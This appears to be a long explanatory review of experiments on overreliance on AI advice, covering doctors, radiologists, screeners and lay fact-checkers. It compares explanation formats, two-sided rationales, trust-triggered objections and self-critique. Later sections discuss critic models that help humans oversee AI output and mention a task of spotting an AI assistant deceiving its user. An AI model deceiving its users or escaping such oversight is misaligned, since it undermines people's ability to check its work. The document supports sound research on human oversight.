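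A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, which makes comparing them fairer than comparing lay people and doctors who did different tasks. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right on at least some cases where the AI was right and on none where it was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points lower among physicians than among students, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience. It was also about seven points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

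Both differences fit the idea that knowledge protects people from accepting wrong AI recommendations, but the "deferential" label doesn't separate deference from ignorance. Someone who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then wrote a different wrong one would still count as deferential. People who are less accurate on their own are also more likely to miss the AI's errors, whether or not they trust it, so it is unsurprising that deferential participants did worse unaided. Among the public, they scored 65.8% alone, against 72.5% for everyone else.

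### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists a task much closer to their daily work. The radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. They typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

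One group had no AI. The other three saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, each in a different format. The plain output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words. The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The step-by-step rationale, or chain of thought, went through the patient's symptoms and scans to reach one diagnosis, in about 190 words.

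| | Plain output | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first answer, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right advice followed (R) | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed (W) | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was correct. Only the step-by-step gain was statistically significant. Radiologists with the step-by-step format were also 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain output and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list. For the list, R and W are based on whether radiologists followed its first answer.

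Some of the gain must come from better advice rather than from the way it was explained, because GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. Correct advice on the extra case, followed 90% of the time, would raise radiologists' average accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points if they would otherwise have got the case wrong, and by one point if they would have got it right 70% of the time anyway. Better advice therefore explains between one and 4.5 of the 7.2 points that separate the two groups.

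Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage statistically. In a model that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists with step-by-step rationales still did better than the other groups. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Radiologists scored 94.0% with it, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain output and 77.6% alone. These cases were easier than average, which left less room for a difference. Even so, the step-by-step advantage seems to come largely from patients for whom the formats differed in the quality of their advice.

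Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons and 25% to 31% of the wrong plain ones. The researchers believe that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. That may be true compared with the list, but the acceptance rates don't show it compared with the plain output. The step-by-step group differed in that it followed more of the correct advice.

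If the radiologists had been checking the reasoning closely, they should also have followed a correct diagnosis less often when its explanation contained a mistake. That happened with the plain output, where R fell from 90% to 81%, and with the list, where it fell from 88% to 75%. With the step-by-step rationale, R was 91% when the explanation was correct and 94% when it contained a mistake. Perhaps the mistakes were minor, or the radiologists overlooked them because the argument as a whole was convincing.

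The list was most harmful when it was wrong. One patient had a melanoma of the eye that had spread to other organs. The step-by-step rationale named melanoma, while the list put metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer, first and left out melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering others. They cite older research in which people underestimated how much a diagram of possible faults had left out.

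That explanation covers only some of the errors. In three of the seven cases where the list's first answer was wrong, the right one appeared further down, and the radiologists only had to choose it. They may have taken the order as a ranking by someone who had already weighed the alternatives. Each format was wrong about a different set of patients, so the list's mistakes may also have been more tempting than those in the other formats. All the radiologists in a group read the same 20 texts, so an unusually persuasive mistake could have moved the group's average.

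No group matched the AI alone. Those given step-by-step rationales came closest, at just under 80%. The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although the list misled them most.

### Trained doctors and deliberate errors

In *Fool Me Once?*, an earlier study, Kayser and colleagues (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners on chest X-rays with text explanations, highlights on the image, or both. Text explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding highlights reduced it. The models have improved a great deal since, but the remedy is still of interest because a highlight shows a trained reader where to check for the shadow described in the text. The primary care physicians in the skin experiment also had the photograph, but often lacked the knowledge to judge it.

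Teaching doctors about AI's weaknesses is another possible remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

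Physicians given the altered advice scored 73.3% on a scale covering their diagnoses, use of evidence and proposed next steps, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Physicians given the altered advice had the correct leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the average understates their effect. If the physicians with altered advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they were right on about 62% of the altered ones. W on those cases would then be at most about 40%, and probably lower, since some of the wrong diagnoses may have been the physicians' own. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of those who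 avoided the errors may not have seen the advice.

The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong AI recommendations after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helps, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group working without AI. Part of the gap between the groups comes from losing good advice on three cases, not from being misled by bad advice, so a doctor who ignored ChatGPT altogether might have scored no better than those who saw its altered recommendations.

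### Advice to reject

Outside medicine, professionals often use AI to screen many applications, and it mostly recommends rejection. Lane and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of screening in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. In their experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some had no AI, some saw only its recommendations, and some also saw written rationales. The rationales mainly made evaluators more willing to follow the AI's advice when it recommended rejection.

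A single figure for W would hide this asymmetry, which matters because the two kinds of wrong acceptance have different consequences. If an evaluator wrongly passes a weak proposal, someone at the next stage will probably notice, but a strong proposal that is wrongly rejected is usually dropped, and nobody finds out that it would have worked. Evaluators then get no feedback on the mistakes that rationales make more common, and the AI will look better in the organisation's records than it is.

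An invented example illustrates how large the effect can be. The AI advises rejecting 70 of 100 proposals, including four good ones. Evaluators follow 60% of these recommendations without a rationale and 80% with one.

| Invented example, 70 proposals the AI would reject | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Poor proposals rejected (of 66) | 39.6 | 52.8 |
| Good proposals rejected (of 4) | 2.4 | 3.2 |
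| Correct decisions | 41.2 | 53.6 |

With the rationale, the evaluators make 12.4 more correct decisions, but the organisation loses a third more of the good proposals. The rationale is worth having only if losing a good proposal costs less than 16.5 times as much as giving a poor one a second look. For a fund whose returns come from a few great successes, losing a good proposal may cost far more.

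It may also be easier to write a convincing rationale for rejection than for acceptance. One serious flaw is enough to reject a proposal, and almost every early-stage idea has one, so a model can nearly always produce a true and relevant objection. To argue for acceptance, it has to address all of the flaws. The same may be true in medicine when an AI advises against a test or referral. Researchers could check this by reporting R and W separately for advice to act and advice not to act.

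### When expertise protects

Professionals can avoid wrong recommendations either by recognising them or by being wary of all recommendations, but only the first shows expertise. The radiologists clearly had some expertise. Their discrimination (d') was between about 1.4 and 2.0 with the plain output, depending on whether the explanation was correct, and about 2.1 with flawed step-by-step explanations. With the list, it fell to 0.8 when the explanations were correct and to slightly below zero when they were not. These doctors had similar training and looked at the same scans, so having the relevant knowledge did not guarantee that they would use it.

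Wariness is the more likely explanation for the primary care physicians. They could name the disease without help in about one case in nine, so they could not have recognised most of the AI's errors from their own knowledge. They also often did not rank the AI's correct advice first, which suggests they were wary of its advice in general.

Experts need to be accurate on the cases that the AI gets wrong, and high average accuracy does not ensure this. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better than people on photographs with subtle signs of disease, while people did better when there were atypical symptoms or something unexpected in the picture. Doctors are well placed to catch the AI's errors on these unusual cases. If better models stop making those errors, the ones that remain may be mostly on cases that doctors also find hard. Doctors' judgement would then protect patients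 less, even though it had not become worse.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations than generalists do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a study of 76 dermatologists, the doctors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases) was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was small, and it was uneven: 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. These averages combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

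Many researchers think that doctors should form an opinion before they see the AI's. Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. This would explain the difference between the two groups, and it is consistent with the earlier experiments in which people who had to decide first accepted wrong advice less often.

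The skin experiment provides only weak evidence that people defer less to AI when they form their own judgment first. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first and reconsidered after it was hidden. Among the public, the share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher in this half than in the other. Among physicians who saw rationales, it was 19 points higher. Neither difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and final accuracy was almost the same in both halves. Columbia DBMI nonetheless concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

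Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make the advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. The better order therefore depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more often right about that kind of case.

Before buying an AI system, a hospital could test whether its own doctors know enough to catch the system's mistakes. It could mix past cases the AI got wrong with cases it got right and have the doctors diagnose them all without help. If the doctors do well on the cases the AI got wrong, they have knowledge that could protect patients, and the hospital can then compare displays to see which one lets them use it. If they do badly, rationales are unlikely to make them good overseers of those cases, and the hospital needs a second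 test or a specialist instead.

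## Showing the case for and against

Most of the rationales in these experiments argued only for the AI's answer, so readers who wanted the other side had to think of it themselves. Several research teams have tried having the program also present some of the case against its answer. Their formats differ, and researchers use the names for these formats loosely. The table shows what a doctor would see in each format if an AI favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia.

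| Format | What the doctor reads | What designers hope it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | Why this is pneumonia and not a blood clot in the lung | Corrects the mistake the doctor was likely to make |
| Two-sided rationale | Reasons why pneumonia may be right, then reasons why it may be wrong | Exposes weak points in the recommendation |
| Top-two answers | Pneumonia and a blood clot, with a short case for each | Keeps a second possibility in mind |
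| Two opposed rationales | A case that it is pneumonia beside a case that it is not, with no verdict | Removes the default answer, so the doctor has to judge |

A contrastive explanation is still one-sided, because it presents only the case against the alternative. It can help a doctor who was wrong, but if the doctor correctly suspects a blood clot and the AI recommends another diagnosis, the explanation gives the doctor a reason to drop the right answer.

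### Reasons for and against one answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided rationales on problems that participants could follow but mostly could not solve. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific and gave each of them eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

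There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, another also saw R1's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. The other two groups saw rationales written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. One group's rationale explained why the answer was correct, and the other's gave up to 250 words on why it might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. The table gives the acceptance rates and the d' and c calculated from them.

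| What came with the answer | R | W | d' | c | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

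Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided rationale helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces and one-sided rationales persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. People who saw the reasoning trace discriminated as well as those who saw the two-sided rationale (a d' of 0.57 against 0.54). Compared with the bare answer, the trace raised R by almost 15 points without raising W, which is a useful result, though Palod and colleagues call the format dangerous.

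They also write that only the two-sided rationale led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the bare answer did. But the summary did both too, by smaller margins. They say that traces and one-sided rationales increased "false trust", their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Yet that share was highest for people who saw no explanation.

The two-sided rationale had the lowest W of the five formats, and its c was almost the same as with the bare answer. At face value, people became better at choosing which answers to accept without becoming more or less willing to accept answers overall. The trace improved their choices by a similar amount but also made them more willing to accept answers overall.

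None of these results is secure, because each figure for R or W rests on about 100 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, chance alone would often produce a seven-point difference between two groups, which is the size of the gap in W between the bare answer and the two-sided rationale. The margin of error on each d' is about ±0.36. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgements and four of the eight problems were the same for everybody. The best-supported differences are the rises in R with the trace and with the one-sided rationale, but these are only about twice their standard errors.

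The text of the objections suggests how a two-sided rationale might help. One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1 answered it correctly. DeepSeek V3 still had to argue against the answer, but it could only list mistakes that somebody might have made, such as mishandling a substitution or getting −1 for a step that equals 1, without identifying any in the solution. A reader who noticed this had some reason to think that the answer was correct. Because the prompt always demanded objections, only their quality could help readers judge an answer.

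Objections may also unsettle people who were right to begin with. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately judged R1's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw it alone, and 61.5% of the time when they also saw the two-sided rationale. Among those who thought they could solve the problem given more time, accuracy was higher with the rationale (64.0%) than without it (47.4%). The first comparison covers only a small share of the problems, so the difference may be due to chance, but a specialist who already has a good answer gains little from a list of ways it could be wrong.

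As in earlier experiments, participants' ratings of the formats were a poor guide to their value. Participants called the one-sided rationale helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided rationale and 57% for the trace. The trace is the only one of the three that R1 produced while working on the problem.

### Two opposed cases and no verdict

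An older experiment left out the recommendation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers. ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) received ten Wikipedia passages about each claim. For one group of 16 people, it wrote a short paragraph saying whether the claim was true and why, and it was correct on 78% of the claims. For another group, it wrote two paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false, which the researchers showed side by side. They call this a contrastive explanation, although it does not explain why one answer is better than the other.

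People who saw the opposed paragraphs never learned which side ChatGPT favoured, so they could not accept or reject its answer. But each claim had only two possible answers, so one can work out how often their choices matched the verdict ChatGPT gave the other group.

| What people saw | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was right | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
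| The claim alone | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided rationale with verdict | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two opposed rationales | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |

Si and colleagues report that the opposed rationales reduced overreliance by 21 points, but they also increased underreliance by 14 points. Both changes were statistically significant, while d' was practically the same with either display. People who read both sides agreed with ChatGPT less, but they were no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

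By the break-even rule, the opposed rationales lead to more correct decisions than the one-sided rationale only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time on these claims, so the opposed rationales lowered accuracy by about six points. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the opposed rationales are better as long as the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. A hospital might accept fewer correct decisions overall to avoid more wrong drug doses, but probably not when sorting appointment requests.

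The same calculation for Palod's experiment gives a similar answer. Compared with the one-sided rationale, the two-sided one lowered R by about six points and W by about eleven, so it produces more correct decisions only when the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. With the ten-to-one penalty, the threshold is about 95%. These figures are as noisy as the acceptance rates behind them, but both experiments suggest that showing the other side helps mainly where the AI is unreliable or its mistakes are serious.

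### When the false side gets a good case

Si and colleagues read people's explanations of their choices after seeing opposed rationales and found that 42% relied on the relative strength of the paragraphs. One participant thought that a supporting paragraph was "trying too hard to make the claim true". Comparing the two sides works only if the true one tends to look more convincing.

Sometimes the case for the false side looked as good as the case for the true one. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. The paragraph in favour repeated that rank, while the paragraph against gave it as fifth. Both cited Wikipedia and gave the same number of wins, so readers could not tell from the text which rank was right, and some chose the wrong side. A one-sided rationale with a correct verdict would have helped them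 more.

In other cases ChatGPT argued the false side so badly that it revealed the answer. Another 27% of the explanations mentioned that both sides had reached the same conclusion. On a claim about the "only" surviving original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, ChatGPT wrote in its defense of the claim that there was more than one. Part of the benefit of opposed rationales in 2023 therefore came from the model's poor arguments for the false side. Newer models may make the false side less obvious, but they may also argue the true side better, so the net effect on readers is hard to predict without new experiments.

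If the AI's verdict is hidden and the cases for and against look equally good, a reader with no other knowledge can only guess, and will be right half the time even if the AI is right 80% of the time. Hiding the verdict helps only if people pick the right side more often than the AI does. Si's participants picked it about 69% of the time, while ChatGPT was right 78% of the time.

Restoring the verdict does not fully solve the problem, because readers have to decide how much weight to give a strong objection. Suppose Si's participants had known ChatGPT's verdict and its accuracy, and had judged the two paragraphs just as well as they did without that information. They sided against ChatGPT on 27% of the claims where it was right and 56% of those where it was wrong, so they were about twice as likely to disagree when it was wrong. A reader's disagreement would therefore lower the odds that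 ChatGPT was right from about 3.5:1 to about 1.7:1, or a 63% chance. A reader who only wanted to be correct as often as possible should still have accepted its answer, even when the other side looked stronger. Overruling it would make sense if a wrong acceptance were at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

A two-sided rationale can therefore create false balance. Two columns of equal length make the answers look equally likely when, judging by the system's record, one may be four times as likely as the other. None of the displays in these experiments showed readers how much more often the favoured side was right.

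### Explaining the mistake that people are likely to make

A contrastive explanation is meant for a different situation, in which the AI is right and the person has a specific wrong answer in mind. Philosophers call the answer being explained the fact and the rejected alternative the foil. Many programs use the model's second-ranked answer as the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, instead used the mistake people were most likely to make.

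Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The researchers trained one simple model on an exercise scientist's choices and another on crowd workers' choices, to predict the common mistake. GPT-4 then explained the difference between the two models' choices in prose. For Natalie, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, that the AI suggested pilates, and that resistance training builds muscle better but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided version listed every reason for pilates and mentioned no alternative.

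The study measured learning by having people answer five questions without help, then 14 with help, then five more without help. After adjustment for scores on the first five, people who had seen the contrastive explanations got 47% of the last five right, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had no AI. While using the AI, people who saw contrastive explanations were no less accurate than those who saw one-sided ones.

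An explanation built around a random foil led to a score of 41%, so aiming at the likely mistake seems to matter, though the difference was only marginally significant. Using each person's own first answer as the foil led to 43%, not significantly different from the result with the predicted mistake, and people felt less competent and less in control. The comparison with the no-AI group may make the explanations look more effective than they were, because Buçinca and colleagues dropped people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had an AI. This does not affect the comparison between the contrastive and one-sided explanations.

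A gain in skill could lower W later, but the format does little to stop people from accepting a wrong recommendation while it is on the screen. The simulated AI was wrong on 29% of the assisted questions, and on those it recommended the most popular mistake. The foil was then the next most popular mistake, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and left out the right one. People already leaning towards the most popular mistake read an argument that confirmed it. An AI that makes the same mistakes as its users would have the same effect in practice.

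### Two answers to choose from

Showing the AI's top two answers, each with its own explanation, at least gives users an argument for an alternative. When Bansal's team tried this on reviews and LSAT questions, people agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but they were no more accurate than with a single explained answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the dermatology study, tried it on much harder material, including graduate-level science, long reading passages, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

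In one study, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, gave its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each, but only on the questions where it was least confident. Forty-six lay people answered with this help. On the 122 test questions, they were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for unaided people and 37.7% for GPT-5-mini alone.

When the model's main answer was right, the two suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance. When the main answer was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, compared with 29% when they rejected the suggestions.

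This evidence for overreliance is weaker than it sounds. Accuracy on the model's mistakes did not fall, and the 12-point difference between the two gains could be due to chance. The questions the model got wrong were also harder for people, so a good suggestion could help less on them. No group saw only one answer, so the experiment cannot show whether adding a second makes people more or less dependent on the AI.

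The results for individual questions are more informative. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving readers of a long story one hypothesis to test. They did harm on tedious questions that a careful person would have answered correctly alone, because people took the suggestion as a shortcut. On 15 questions where both suggestions were wrong, most people followed the AI to a wrong answer, although most unaided people had answered correctly. On 18 other such questions, most people who saw the suggestions still answered correctly.

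People also tended to settle on the first suggestion. In the logic puzzles and science questions where most of them failed to use a correct suggestion, the correct one was often listed second. The radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses made the same kind of mistake. Showing a second answer cannot do much to keep readers considering an alternative if they assume the first answer is right because it is listed first.

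### Objections only for people who trust too much

If objections make people reject good advice as well as bad, designers could show objections only to people who are accepting too much advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with real people and a simulated AI. Lay people answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

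Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. When the AI was wrong, they switched 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they refused to switch 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

One group saw objections only when their last trust rating was 9 or 10. In these objections, written by GPT-4o, the AI kept its answer but admitted a doubt, for example that laryngitis was probably right but that pain around one tonsil might point to another infection. At those high-trust moments, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than for people who saw no objections. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by more, 19% to 36%, which suggests that people also rejected fewer right answers. If so, the objections helped people tell right answers from wrong ones instead of just making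 them accept fewer answers.

Objections that appeared on every problem helped less. In the version with an overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at high-trust moments than people who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining objections that always appear. Palod's participants saw only eight problems each, which is probably too few for this to happen.

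Random assignment to displays does not ensure that the people who reached a trust rating of 9 out of 10 were comparable across groups, because trust ratings changed during the experiment, partly in response to the display people saw. Also, in most groups, fewer than ten people had at least three relevant decisions at the extremes of trust, so a few people could have produced much of the effect.

In a further test on science questions, a forced ten-second pause when trust was high also lowered overreliance without any new text, so the content of the objection may not be what helped. A pause is also easier to build than an objection and avoids the risk of showing a false one.

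The last experiment used a real language model, the small LLaMA-3.1-8B, instead of a simulated AI. People saw an argument for a different answer from the model's when their trust was high, and an argument for the model's answer when their trust was low. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4% with the arguments and 56.4% without them, and underreliance at low trust was 44.4% with them and 65.1% without.

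A deployed system would first need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the record of each session, including how often the AI had recently been right, but none of their five methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. The system would have to keep asking users how much they trust it, and those users, unlike these participants, would seldom have just seen the right answer.

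## Self-critique, and showing evidence without a verdict

An objection that appears on every recommendation, or whenever a reader's trust is high, doesn't help the reader judge whether a particular recommendation is wrong. With self-critique, a model could instead review its own recommendation and state what may be wrong with it only when the review finds a problem. Testers can count how often these objections appear on wrong advice and on right advice, as they can for a track flag. How much a reader can learn from an objection depends on the gap between those two rates.

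### What an alarm is worth

In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A good critic flags 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones. A blind critic, which tends to miss the same things as the AI, flags only 25% of the wrong ones and the same 20% of the right ones.

| Invented example, per 100 cases | Good critic | Blind critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged (of 20) | 12 | 5 |
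| Right recommendations flagged (of 80) | 16 | 16 |
| Share wrong among flagged recommendations | 43% | 24% |
| Share wrong among unflagged recommendations | 11% | 19% |

Without a critic, 20% of the recommendations are wrong. The good critic moves that figure far up or down, but the blind critic only moves it to 19% or 24%.

Even the good critic's flagged recommendations are right 57% of the time, so a flag alone is not a reason to reject one. In a task with two possible answers, rejecting every flagged recommendation would be worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance were more than 1.3 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The flag is more useful for deciding which recommendations to check. Someone who checked the 28 flagged cases and got them all right would cut the errors from 20 to 8. With the blind critic, checking the 21 flagged cases would catch five errors, compared with about four for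 21 cases picked at random.

Shared blind spots are a particular worry when the critic and the adviser are the same model. A model that mistook a shadow on a scan for a tumour when it made the diagnosis will probably do so again on review, although it may well catch an arithmetic error. Each alarm is also less likely to be correct as the AI improves. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the good critic would raise about 16 false alarms for every true one, and people might reasonably start ignoring them.

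The line under a chat window warning that the AI can make mistakes is the extreme case. It appears with all advice, right or wrong, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot help anyone choose which advice to reject. At most, it makes people warier in general, which would lower R along with W.

### Model critiques shown to people

The idea of showing people a model's criticism of its own work predates ChatGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. They expected this to work because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. People then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight model-written critiques on screen.

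People who saw the model's critiques found fault with 78% of its summaries, compared with 54% for people who didn't, and they rated the summaries lower (4.9 out of 7 against 5.6). Some of the extra faults may have been spurious, since a reader can accept a bad criticism of a good summary. To check, the researchers also used summaries that people had written with a deliberate flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The people who planted the flaws judged a similar share of the readers' criticisms valid in both groups (71% and 73%).

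The results on planted flaws are the better evidence, but they come from a model criticising a person's work, not its own. People were also asked only to find faults, not to accept or reject summaries, so the study cannot show how many good summaries they would have rejected.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models were worse at explaining an answer's flaw than at detecting that the answer was flawed, and larger models did not close the gap. If that is still true, a score for how likely an answer is to be wrong may warn users better than a paragraph of self-criticism. The score would have to be accurate, unlike ChatGPT's overconfident probabilities in Cohen's LSAT experiment.

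In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a separate critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into the code and then ranked critiques of it. Because they knew where the bug was, they were less likely to rank a fluent critique highly if it missed the bug.

The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than the reviewers did. Reviewers who started from the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone. They invented fewer bugs than it did, but more than reviewers without help. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also invented more, the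 same trade-off as in making an alarm more sensitive.

In a further test, the critic reviewed answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the critic picks out suspicious answers, as intended, but plausible critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to lower their ratings.

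Using a different model does not guarantee independent judgement. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model, so they may have shared some blind spots. Both OpenAI studies are also old by late-2026 standards, and today's models would catch much more.

When a critique is too hard to judge, someone can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this was effective in experiments where people judged chains of criticism by other people or by AI. It suggests that each further level shifts attention from details to more general principles. For chains made up only of AI systems, it recommends training models to identify critical errors instead of just adding up the judgements from the level below.

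### Self-critique for the person who decides

Few experiments isolate a model criticising its own recommendation to the person who must accept or reject it, which is the case that matters most here. In Palod's two-sided rationales, the objections came from a different model and appeared every time. In Srinivasan and Thomason's main experiments, the AI was simulated, and the person's trust triggered the objections, not any sign of an error.

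Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, came closer. They built a tool for shortlisting, such as choosing job applicants to interview from a spreadsheet. The AI suggested factors for ranking the candidates. In one version, each factor came with a warning of up to two sentences, which the researchers call a provocation, describing the factor's risks, biases or limits and sometimes proposing an alternative. They observed and questioned 24 people and concluded that provocations can prompt critical thinking, depending on things like how urgent the task is, how much the user knows and whether the user can act on the warning. A shortlist has no single right answer, so the study cannot give R or W. Every suggestion in that version also carried a warning, so the presence of a warning could not show users which suggestions were worse.

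Making people doubt a reply may not stop them from accepting its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose replies contained planted errors. A common pattern among those who relied on it heavily was to hesitate over a reply, ask the chatbot about it and then accept the error anyway. This is a correlation, but it matches Kim's small think-aloud study, where further conversation seldom changed anyone's answer. A self-critique that only sends the reader back to the same model for reassurance would probably achieve little.

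*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest controlled test that reports acceptance rates. A mid-sized open model checked eight claims from fact-checking websites and got half of them wrong. The 208 readers saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two expandable boxes showing the documents it had used. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation that justified the verdict. Another read an uncertainty explanation, which described the passages that had raised or lowered the model's certainty. The table gives each group's acceptance rates and the d' and c calculated from them.

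| Text shown with the verdict | R | W | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

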